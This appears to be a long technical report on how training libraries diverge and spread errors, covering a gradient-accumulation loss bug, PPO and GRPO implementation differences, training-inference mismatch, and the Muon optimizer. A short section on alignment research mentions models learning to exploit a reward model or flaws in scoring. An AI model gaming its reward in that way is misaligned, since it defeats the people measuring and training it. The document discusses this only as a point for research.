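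DeepSpeed, another training library, had a narrower fault, which arose when a user combined a loss from DeepSpeed's own version of a model with one taken directly from the model inside it. Tanaka found in *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* that the library divided only the first loss by the number of parts, leaving the second too large.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these libraries copied the original error from another. The developers more likely shared an assumption. PyTorch programmers commonly use an average loss, and it is easy to average those averages again by mistake. A search for copied code would have missed this, so the most direct way to find the error was to run the same calculation both ways on texts of different lengths.

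### One file per model

Hugging Face's repair was harder because of how the company organised Transformers, which contains code for more than 400 model architectures. Programmers usually try to write each routine once and reuse it, but Hugging Face's developers put all the code needed to run a model in a single file, even if most of it repeated code from other files. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself*, they had more or less copied the attention code into over 50 files by 2022.

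They had several reasons. Many users study or change the model code, and somebody interested in BERT, an influential language model from 2018, needs to read only one file. A contributor can fix that file without breaking a hundred other models. BERT's form of attention once looked like a natural standard, but later models handled word positions differently or split long texts into chunks, and each new variant would have complicated any shared code. Researchers also rarely change a model after publishing it, so the developers expected few changes that would affect every file, though the loss repair turned out to be one.

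To keep copied code consistent, Sylvain Gugger, one of the maintainers, devised a system in which a comment beginning "Copied from" names the original function or class. DeBERTa-v2, for example, has code marked as a copy of DeBERTa's. A script requires the copy to stay identical apart from the model's name, and if somebody repairs the original, the script makes the same change in the copy. Within one repository, this system largely solved the problem of fixes not reaching copies. SGLang's flawed file also had a comment crediting vLLM, but no script used it to pass on a repair.

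However, the script only worked on code that somebody had marked. Hugging Face's *Modular transformers* acknowledges that repeated components tended to diverge as developers fixed some and not others. The repetition also kept growing. One five-line function for encoding word positions appears in more than 70 files. In the Hacker News discussion, the user imjonse described the loss fix as an example of the policy's main disadvantage, since developers had to apply it to every model separately.

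### Modular definitions and version 5

Hugging Face's developers have since replaced many of the marked copies with modular files. A contributor writes a short file that describes how a new model differs from existing ones, and a script expands it into a complete model file. The short file for GLM, a Chinese language model, reuses one component from Microsoft's Phi-3 unchanged and adapts Llama's attention by altering one layer. Users still read and run the complete file, so they can follow the whole model in one place.

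As a result, contributors have much less to write. Cuenca (2026), in *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers*, reports a drop from more than 6,000 lines per model to about 200. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) reports that the model code people maintain by hand used to grow by about 362 lines a day and now grows by about 25. This count excludes the expanded files, so it measures the maintainers' work rather than the size of the library.

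A correction to Llama's code can now reach the many models defined from it when developers rerun the script, and a mistake would spread the same way. Some models still have no modular file, and those that handle images have no common starting point comparable to Llama.

The developers published the first release candidate of version 5 of Transformers on 1 December 2025. They kept the rule of one file per model but relaxed it slightly by moving the faster kinds of attention into shared code and leaving a basic version in each model's file. They also dropped support for TensorFlow and Flax, two alternatives to PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the library is installed more than 3 million times a day.

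The files can still depart from the library's conventions. Hugging Face's *mlinter* (2026) describes models that passed their tests but crashed later, when someone divided their layers among several GPUs. The developers now write automatic checks for such problems, and had about 15 in April 2026. Each check tests all new models, including those that AI agents write, for a problem found in an earlier model.

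### Who relies on Transformers

Some projects port models from Transformers. Their developers rewrite the code for their own program and compare the results with the original. llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, is written in C and C++ and needs its own version of each model. Its creator, Georgi Gerganov, called Transformers "the go-to place for reference AI model implementations". Awni Hannun of MLX, a library for Apple computers, said he had lost count of how often he had used Transformers as a source of truth. Cuenca says that developers of such libraries typically start from the Transformers version.

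Other projects install Transformers as a dependency, including Unsloth, which builds on it to train models. vLLM and SGLang have their own code for many popular models, but a user can also tell either engine to run the Transformers version. The engine then substitutes its own attention routine, so vLLM can still use its paged cache. Chenyang Zhao of SGLang said this let the team spend less time rewriting models and more time making them fast. Hugging Face's developers have in turn added paged attention to Transformers, and they link this work to vLLM's.

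Hugging Face published most of these statements in its announcement of version 5, so the partners quoted had good reason to be complimentary. The statements show that the projects use Transformers as a reference, but not how much of their traffic runs on its files. Both engines' developers presumably still write their own code for the models where speed matters most.

### One reference or several

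Because the Trainer's users relied on a common reference, they got the corrected average by upgrading one package, while torchtune's developers had to work out their own fix and made two more mistakes in the process. More people should also read a widely used file, and they may find errors that would go unnoticed in a little-used one.

The loss error is a reason not to rely too heavily on those readers. Atry and others had explained it clearly, but the faulty code stayed in place for more than a year afterwards. One obstacle was that many people depended on the existing behaviour. Hugging Face's developers promise never to break public functions, which protects users' programs but makes a long-standing error harder to correct. The repair spread quickly once it existed because Hugging Face's code was the common reference, but that status probably also delayed it.

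Ports add another risk, because developers who test a port by comparing it with Transformers will treat an error in Transformers as correct and may even change good code to match it. A mistake in a model's attention code could reach users of llama.cpp or SGLang this way, but the loss error could not, because an engine that only runs models does not calculate a training loss. Hugging Face's developers compare their version of a new model with its creators' code when they can. Other projects lose this independent check if they compare their own versions only with Hugging Face's.

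torchtune's third fault shows what a separate implementation can contribute. Its loss curves gave almost no sign of trouble. But one user had noticed that torchtune's gradients were much smaller than those from other training software, such as NVIDIA's NeMo. If both libraries had taken the calculation from the same source, the numbers would have matched and the comparison would have revealed nothing. One shared definition is probably still the better arrangement for most of the 400 architectures, since few people would maintain several good versions of each. For the most widely used models and for the training calculation, a second version written from the original paper is worth the duplicated work.

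Such checks matter more if the reference's reviewers are short of time. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* warned that AI agents were writing more changes and comments than the project's maintainers could keep up with, and asked first-time contributors not to use agents for now.

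## Reinforcement learning algorithms that differ from library to library

In ordinary training, a library adjusts a model to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the library adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed most of the methods on video games and simulated robots. AI developers now also use them to teach language models to follow instructions and solve mathematical problems.

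Many open-source libraries offer the same few algorithms under the same names. Their developers usually implement an algorithm from its paper, though some copy another library's code. Two versions of one algorithm can give very different results, yet researchers often switch between libraries as if the choice made no difference.

### What PPO's formula leaves open

One of the most common algorithms is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and each action is a token. The library collects a batch of attempts and then updates the weights several times on that batch, and PPO limits how far these updates can move the policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the objective for language models as the average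 over answers of

Σₜ min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ), where rₜ = π(oₜ) ÷ π_old(oₜ)

Here π(oₜ) is the probability that the current model assigns to token t of the answer, and π_old(oₜ) is the probability the model assigned when it generated the answer. Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. The clip function keeps the ratio π(oₜ)/π_old(oₜ) within ε of 1. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further.

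The formula leaves many decisions to the programmer, including how to estimate the advantage, what to do when a time limit cuts a game short, and how to prepare images from the game before they are fed to the network. To estimate the advantage, PPO libraries usually train a second network, the value model.

Developers also add their own safeguards. If a token has a negative advantage but has become ten times as likely since the model wrote it, PPO's formula gives it a very large weight. verl, a training library that began at the Chinese company ByteDance, offers a variant called dual-clip PPO. With its default setting, such a token stops affecting the update once it is more than three times as likely as when the model wrote it. A user who moved to a library without this safeguard would be using a different version of PPO.

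### Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such implementation choices matter in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They had found 23 research papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. In a small trial of five versions of an older algorithm, DQN, on three Atari games, scores differed greatly.

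They then compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. One was OpenAI's original, in its library Baselines. The others came from RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL. The researchers gave all five the same published settings and trained each one five times on every game, which makes 1,400 runs. The whole study took about 10,000 GPU hours. They scored each run as

score = (average reward − random player's reward) ÷ (human's reward − random player's reward)

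using the last 100 games of the run. A score above 1 is better than a professional human tester.

Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15 per cent. The three better implementations were about equal overall, but their average rewards differed significantly in nine games. With 56 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three would look significant by chance, so some of the nine differences may not be real. Others clearly are, such as the one in Chopper Command, where Baselines averaged 841 points and Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL both averaged more than 5,500.

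To find the causes, Hundal and colleagues read the code of the three better implementations, removed one difference at a time and retrained. The maximum length of a game was the difference that mattered. Baselines used a package called Gym, which by default let a game run past 108,000 frames (half an hour of play). The other two used its successor, Gymnasium, which stopped games at 108,000 frames. In Atlantis, Baselines had averaged 2.09 million points, more than twice as many as either of the others. With the same cap, it averaged 0.85 million, and the three implementations no longer differed significantly in Atlantis or in two other games.

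| Difference | Effect | Could reading another library have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a game | Explained three of the nine games | Not easily, because the limit was a default in a dependency |
| Function for limiting large gradients | Did not explain the differences | Yes |
| Averaging gradients over several processes | Did not explain the differences | Yes |
| Handling of time limits, and clipping of value estimates | May explain the other six games | Yes |
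| Misleading example in Tianshou | Explained Tianshou's low scores | Probably, by comparing the examples |

The last column is a judgement based on the descriptions of the faults. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found the fourth difference after the researchers reported the problem, but nobody had yet confirmed its effect by retraining. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to their example code, so those results are not evidence that its version of PPO was wrong, although many users start from such examples too. RLlib's low scores were unexplained, and Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured it wrongly.

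Developers could also have found the differences in DQN by reading the code. Stable Baselines3 started reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, while Google's library Dopamine started much later. DQN's creators had vouched for Dopamine's version, so anyone writing a new version had a good reference to check against.

The researchers also repeated part of a 2017 study that had recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. They used a different implementation, from Stable Baselines3. The original study had found one network size and one reward scale better than the alternatives. The new runs confirmed only its advice on batch size. A smaller network did as well as the recommended one, and the reward scale made no clear difference.

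Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but no setting that had lost became the winner in either case. They also compared their runs with the published results without rerunning the original code, so their stricter statistics or a change in the simulator could account for part of the difference. Even so, a researcher who followed the 2017 advice with another library might have seen no benefit from two of its three recommendations.

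### From DeepSeek's paper into the libraries

PPO is expensive for language models because the value model takes up memory and computing time. In early 2024, DeepSeek's researchers published group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without one. The model writes a group of G answers to each question, and the library judges each answer against the others:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β × KL

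Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

In these formulas, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, Rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β sets how strongly the library penalises that movement. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whereas PPO usually estimates a separate advantage for each token, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* explains.

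Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The formula does not specify which of the two common definitions of standard deviation to use. verl calls PyTorch's default function, which gives 0.5, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. The other definition gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. This choice is harmless if all groups of answers are the same size, because it scales every advantage equally.

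Several libraries added GRPO, and more did so after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Three of the best known are verl, Hugging Face's TRL and the independent project OpenRLHF. According to comments in verl's source code, its PPO loss and its code for estimating advantages are adapted from TRL, and the file has a Hugging Face copyright notice at the top. The function for GRPO's advantages has no such credit, so verl's developers appear to have borrowed the design and added it to the copied code.

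ModelScope's developers then adapted the same loss for another library, Trinity-RFT, and state in the *trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn.ppo_policy_loss* module that they modified verl's file. OpenRLHF's developers, by contrast, thank two earlier projects, ColossalChat and DeepSpeedChat, for their influence on OpenRLHF's code design in its early stages. This acknowledgment does not establish whether they copied any code.

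Many other projects depend on one of these libraries. Among the popular projects that *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) lists as of October 2026, Unsloth and ms-swift build their reinforcement learning on TRL, ART trains through both Unsloth and TRL, and rLLM trains through verl. A researcher who ran the same experiment in Unsloth, ms-swift and TRL would therefore have much less independent evidence than one who ran it in three unrelated libraries.

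### Why GRPO is lenient on long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's objective is biased because it divides by the length of each answer. If two wrong answers have the same advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token in the longer answer gets only a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours longer answers when the model is wrong. It favours shorter ones when the model is right, because each token in a short correct answer gets a larger reward.

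They also found that dividing by the standard deviation favours some questions over others. The standard deviation is smaller when a model gets one of eight answers right than when it gets four right, so the library gives the harder question about one and a half times as much weight. Questions that are too easy get the same extra weight as ones that are too hard.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. Other developers use a third rule, which averages over all the tokens in a group or batch together. For the two wrong answers above, the rules give each token these weights:

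| Rule | Token in the 100-token answer | Token in the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 1/200 | 1/2,000 |
| Average over all tokens | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 |
| Dr. GRPO, with a limit of 4,000 tokens | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 |

Averaging over all tokens gives every token in a pair of answers the same weight, but some bias can remain between pairs. Each token has a weight of 1/200 if both answers have 100 tokens, and 1/2,000 if both have 1,000. Dr. GRPO gives each token the same weight regardless of answer length.

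Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions. With both methods, answers became longer as rewards rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the improvement had slowed. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. Many researchers had taken the growing answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero as a sign of deeper reasoning. Some of that growth may have come from GRPO's division by length, though nobody retrained R1-Zero to find out.

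The effect on accuracy seems to be modest. The controlled comparison showed shorter answers at about the same accuracy. *Rollout Cards* (2026) attributes a 7.3-point gain over another model, SimpleRL-Zero-7B, on a mathematics test to the change in averaging alone. But SimpleRL-Zero-7B was trained with PPO, so the two models differed in more than how they averaged the loss. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little net effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers largely balance out, and that it is more serious in a related method, GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones and found the same trends with the original and the unbiased version.

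### Whether the libraries inherited the bias

Liu and colleagues examined the PPO losses in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero and found the same bias in all five, even though PPO's formula doesn't divide by length. The bias was there before DeepSeek published GRPO, so GRPO cannot have been the source.

The same fault appears in five libraries, but it probably has at most three separate origins, in TRL, OpenRLHF and Open-Reasoner-Zero. verl most likely inherited it from TRL, which its developers credit for the function that contained the fault. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology team behind SimpleRL-Zero used OpenRLHF, according to OpenRLHF. Nobody has shown that even the remaining three origins are independent.

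Liu and colleagues speculate that the habit of dividing by length came from training on ordinary text packed into equal blocks, where it does no harm. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the division has a different effect. Their explanation is plausible, since the averaging error with gradient accumulation was also harmless when lengths were equal.

The correction reached Hugging Face's TRL library within 40 days. Liu and colleagues published their paper on 21 March 2025, and a copy of the *TRL documentation* from April 2025 gives a loss without the division by each answer's length and cites their paper as the reason. verl and OpenRLHF also offer options named after Dr. GRPO.

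But the paper's finding spread faster and more completely than its proposed fix, and the libraries mostly settled on a different rule. Averaging over all tokens is now the default in verl, OpenRLHF and PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, TorchRL. It is also the main formula in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which states that this rule reduces the bias but does not remove it completely.

### When two engines give different probabilities

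A reinforcement learning library has to generate answers as well as learn from them, and OpenRLHF's developers estimate that generating them takes 80 per cent of the time. Most libraries therefore generate answers with a fast serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and adjust the weights with separate training software. Installing an engine as a dependency gives developers this speed without writing their own, but it also introduces a new source of error.

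Given the same weights and text, the two programs should calculate the same probabilities, but in practice their results differ slightly. They use different GPU routines, and adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The library then trains on answers from a model that is not quite the one it is adjusting. PPO's clipping does not correct this. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities, which clipping limits, from the ratio between the two programs' probabilities.

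*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences matter. The researchers built an engine, VeXact, that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training software, and compared it with vLLM. For most tokens, vLLM's probabilities were very close to the training software's, but for a few, one probability was nearly three times the other.

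The first experiment used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm without clipping, to train a model with 30 billion parameters. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. In a GRPO experiment with a smaller model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it collapsed almost to zero in one version and to about 0.4 in another. One common warning sign, a measure of how far the model has moved from its earlier version, hardly changed during the first stage of the collapse.

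These results are strong because the engine was the only intended difference. But many developers have trained good models with vLLM, often with a correction.

The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the engine gave it 0.2, the ratio is 1.5. A few very large ratios could dominate the update, so truncated importance sampling caps them, often at 2. A masked version discards tokens or whole answers with extreme ratios.

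Researchers introduced truncated importance sampling for this purpose in 2025. A pull request from verl (2025), merged on 30 August, extended it to a second loss function, so the library's standard loss must have had it by then. TRL now applies it by default when a user generates answers with vLLM. TRL's developers also added a lower limit, inspired by a method called IcePop. OpenRLHF offers both methods. *P1-VL* (2026), about a model for physics problems, describes using the masked version.

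In the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), the correction sometimes only delayed the collapse. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish errors in the engine's arithmetic, which stay about the same size during training, from the use of outdated weights. Many libraries let the engine keep generating answers with old weights while the trainer updates its own, and the gap between the two sets of weights then grows with each update.

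A very small model was trained on an arithmetic game under each condition. It solved 8.2 per cent of the test problems before training and 46.5 per cent after training without a mismatch.

| Method | Engine with less precise numbers | Engine with outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
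| Importance sampling and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the systematic push that disagreement between the engines creates regardless of the answers' quality. It fully repaired the damage from imprecise arithmetic but much less of the damage from outdated weights. The runs lasted only 40 steps, so they are better evidence of which corrections fail early than of which would last.

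PPO's result of zero is another case of two versions sharing a name. Other researchers had found that PPO still worked with outdated weights. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to which earlier model the clipping uses for comparison. Their runs used the trainer's model from just before each batch, rather than the older model that had written the answers.

Developers can also prevent the mismatch by making the two programs compute the same probabilities. VeXact does this with GPU routines that add numbers in a fixed order, which extend earlier ones from the company Thinking Machines. vLLM's developers used the same routines to match a trainer's probabilities exactly, but Hugging Face notes that this still reduced speed substantially in November 2025.

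### What this means for alignment research

Alignment researchers often train a model with reinforcement learning and then measure whether it has become, for example, more honest or more likely to exploit flaws in the scoring. Their conclusions could depend on which library they used. This is an inference, because the studies above measured only scores in games and mathematics. But the differences those studies found are in the calculation that determines which behaviour is strengthened, and safety training uses the same calculation.

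One example is the KL penalty in GRPO's formula, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that this matters when a second model assigns the rewards, because that model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A program that checks mathematical answers doesn't have this weakness, which is partly why many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty. TRL now leaves it out by default. verl does too, but recommends turning it on for GRPO. Two people could both report using GRPO to train a model for helpfulness, but the one who used TRL's defaults could find that the model learned to exploit the reward model, while the one who followed verl's recommendation might see less of this.

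*Rollout Cards* reports that three training defaults differ between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF without warning, and that a single TRL settings file contains five incompatible variants of GRPO. It also lists faults that did not stop training. For example, verl's engine returned empty answers, and OpenRLHF's reward curves differed between two minor releases of vLLM, even with the same random seed. The OpenRLHF case shows that a result can change even when the researcher's library has not.

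Large effects are more likely to hold when the library changes. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one's own answers. GRPO used computing power more efficiently in all three training systems tested, including two versions of verl. In one comparison GRPO scored 0.542 and distillation 0.013, and small differences in averaging would hardly close that gap. A safety study that finds a difference of two or three points between training methods has much less room for error, and its authors should repeat it in an unrelated library before relying on the result.

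### Differential testing

Hundal and colleagues used differential testing, a software engineering method in which a tester gives several programs the same input and checks whether their outputs differ. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output in advance, which helps in reinforcement learning because nobody can say what score a correct implementation of PPO should reach in a new game.

Even one program's results vary by chance from run to run, so the researchers compared sets of runs. For each game, they took every pair of runs from two libraries and counted how often the first library's run was better. With five runs each there are 25 pairs, so 20 wins would give a probability of 0.8. They averaged this over all the games and resampled the runs to estimate the uncertainty. Using a large set of games mattered because a commonly used subset, chosen to save computing time, would have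 missed the differences in six of the nine games.

Comparing whole training runs across libraries covers everything, but it is slow and does not locate the fault. Comparing single functions is faster and more precise, but many functions have no counterpart in other libraries because each library divides up the work differently. Hundal and colleagues recommend that developers run these comparisons automatically whenever they change a library, and Tianshou's developers said they already planned to.

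Comparing libraries works only if they are independent. verl's PPO loss would probably have matched TRL's on the length bias, because one came from the other. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL had the same limit on game length because both used Gymnasium, so comparing only those two would not have revealed that the limit mattered. Before choosing which libraries to compare, a tester needs to know where their code came from and what they install.

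Even unrelated libraries can share the same error. Liu and colleagues found the length bias in all five of the PPO losses they examined by comparing the code with PPO's published formula. Comparing the losses only with one another might well have shown nothing wrong.

Differential testing works much better for the mismatch between engines. A developer can run the same text through the serving engine and the trainer, with the same weights, and compare the probabilities token by token. This requires no training run, and *Rollout Cards* mentions a tool that does it for verl and vLLM.

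## The Muon optimizer: from a public speed contest to large models

Keller Jordan introduced the Muon optimizer in October 2024 in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. This interval of about nine months is a fair guide to how long a published improvement takes to reach a large developer, and it includes the work Moonshot still had to do to modify Muon after copying the idea.

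### The contest

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. All use eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each run is timed until the model's average loss on text it has not seen reaches 3.28, which is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely next tokens. Anyone who beats the record publishes the code and training logs, and the next contestant starts from that code.

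The contest's repository, *modded-nanogpt*, also descends from earlier code, namely NanoGPT and llm.c, two projects by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's program needed 45 minutes to reach the target in May 2024. Contestants had cut this to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to under a minute and a half by March 2026. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a new record of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as Karpathy's program.

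Most contestants made only small gains. Brunborg's list of past records includes a run of 25 changes that cut the time from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds, though no single change saved more than 3.6 per cent. Someone working alone who found five average changes would have saved about 6 per cent, but because contestants built on one another's code, the group saved 27 per cent.

The latest record breaks this pattern. Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in one step by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold gain is larger than the roughly fivefold gain from all the earlier changes since the start of 2025. The hints may help larger models much less, since those models have far more room to learn such short sequences themselves.

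### What contestants borrowed and what they invented

Most of the early gains came from techniques already published elsewhere; Muon was the main exception. Later contestants had fewer obvious techniques left to try and relied more on their own ideas. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the contestants, describes how the record fell from about 3 minutes in July 2025 to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and roughly estimates how much time each change saved.

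| Change | Saving | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention 3, a faster attention routine | 3 seconds | Dependency, installed through a Hugging Face library |
| Polar Express, a more accurate calculation inside Muon | 1 second | Borrowed design, from a paper |
| Updating the token embeddings only on every second step | 4 seconds | Apparently new |
| Backout, which subtracts part of the earlier layers' output before the prediction | 2 seconds | Apparently new |
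| Smear, which adds a little of the previous token to each token | 1.5 seconds | Apparently new |

Smear, for example, is a change that came from studying the model itself. Attention heads in a transformer often only attend to the previous token, which takes a lot of computation for a simple job. The contestant instead mixed some of each token directly into the next, and the model learned to add about 7 per cent on average.

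The same contestant did not work in AI, had no colleagues in the field, and had been studying language models in their spare time for six months. Open code and a clear score made it possible for an outsider to improve on specialists' work within weeks. Some readers objected to the post for this reason, and one argued that publishing even small improvements advances AI capabilities and does nothing for safety. The contestant replied that the leading laboratories were probably far ahead already, and compared the worry to asking whether a school chemistry lesson might lead to nuclear weapons. However, at least one large developer did adopt Muon, a method from the contest, which partly counters that reply.

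### How Muon works

Most of a transformer's weights are arranged in matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The usual optimizer, AdamW, ignores this arrangement. Like Adam, on which it is based, it scales each weight's update separately, so every weight moves by roughly the same amount. The blog post *Muon* describes this as treating a matrix like "a bag of scalars", meaning unrelated numbers.

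Muon treats each matrix as a whole. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, it takes these steps:

1. Update the momentum, a running total of recent gradients: M ← μM + G
2. Divide by the overall size of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries: X = M ÷ ‖M‖
3. Repeat five times: X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315
4. Adjust the weights: W ← W − ηX, where η is the learning rate

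The third step is called a Newton–Schulz iteration. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Orthogonalising a matrix means setting all of its singular values to 1 while keeping the directions. Doing this exactly is slow on a GPU, but the iteration needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. Each round changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵:

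| Starting value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The singular values never settle at 1, because Jordan chose coefficients for speed over accuracy. Each round multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.4, so five rounds are enough to make a direction that started a hundred times weaker roughly as strong as the others.

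A small example shows how this differs from AdamW. Suppose the gradient of a matrix with two rows and two columns stays at

1.01  0.99
0.99  1.01

Nearly all of this gradient is one pattern, in which all four weights move together. In a second pattern, a hundred times weaker, the weights on one diagonal rise and those on the other fall. AdamW moves all four weights by the same amount, so the second pattern disappears. Muon gives both patterns the same strength, producing an update of about 0.7 on the main diagonal and almost zero elsewhere.

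The usual explanation for Muon's success is that a few strong patterns dominate the gradients, although the weaker ones also contain useful information. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running total per weight instead of two. It applies only to the matrices in a model's hidden layers, so developers still use AdamW or a similar optimizer for the token embeddings and other parameters. According to the Python package's page, *Muon optimizer*, Muon improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35.

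### What larger models needed

Moonshot's researchers published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* in February 2025, less than five months after Jordan's record. They reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 per cent of the computation. They also trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. But Jordan's version didn't work well enough at this scale without changes.

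First, Moonshot added weight decay, which AdamW already includes and which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, the weights in Moonshot's longer runs kept growing until the 16-bit numbers used in training could no longer represent them and the layers' outputs precisely. Contest runs are too short for this to become a problem.

Moonshot's researchers also changed the size of the updates. In a fully orthogonalised matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry (the root mean square) is 1/√max(A, B). That is 0.036 for a 768 by 768 matrix, as in the contest's model, but only 0.011 for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, so the same learning rate moves each weight in the larger matrix less than a third as far. The researchers multiplied the update by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the typical entry 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. This is close to the usual size of AdamW's updates and,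 according to PyTorch, lets developers reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW. That is a major benefit to a company that can't afford to tune a large model by trial and error.

Splitting a large model across many GPUs caused a third difficulty. AdamW can update each fragment of a matrix separately, but the Newton–Schulz iteration needs the whole matrix in one place. Moonshot's engineers therefore wrote a version that gathers each matrix, orthogonalises it and distributes the result.

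Moonshot encountered another problem while developing Kimi K2. When its researchers trained larger models with Muon, the attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, sometimes grew so large that training became unstable. The contest's model avoids this by normalising its queries and keys, but that method did not suit K2, which uses DeepSeek's compressed form of attention. Moonshot instead checked the largest score in each attention head after every step. If that score, S, exceeded 100, the program multiplied the head's query weights and key weights each by √(100/S). A score of 400, for example, would halve both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and this rescaling MuonClip, and reported that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden rise in the loss.

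The contest supplied the central idea, but Moonshot's engineers had to find out for themselves what went wrong at scale. They then published their corrections, so the next company did not have to repeat the work. The developers of GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model from July 2025, also used Muon. PyTorch now includes the optimizer and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's rules for the size of the updates. Another version of PyTorch's documentation adds a third rule, by the researcher Jeremy Bernstein. Developers no longer have to copy Jordan's file or rewrite the method themselves, and they can use a correction worked out on a much larger model.

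### How much Muon saves

Other researchers have measured a smaller benefit than Moonshot did. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings separately. They argued that many earlier comparisons had overstated the benefit of new optimizers because researchers had not tuned AdamW carefully, or had compared the models before the end of training, when their ranking can still change.

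The fastest optimizers in their tests, including Muon, all treated weights as matrices. But their speedup over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A factor of 1.1 would save about 9 per cent of the computation, whereas Moonshot's figure implies a saving of nearly half.

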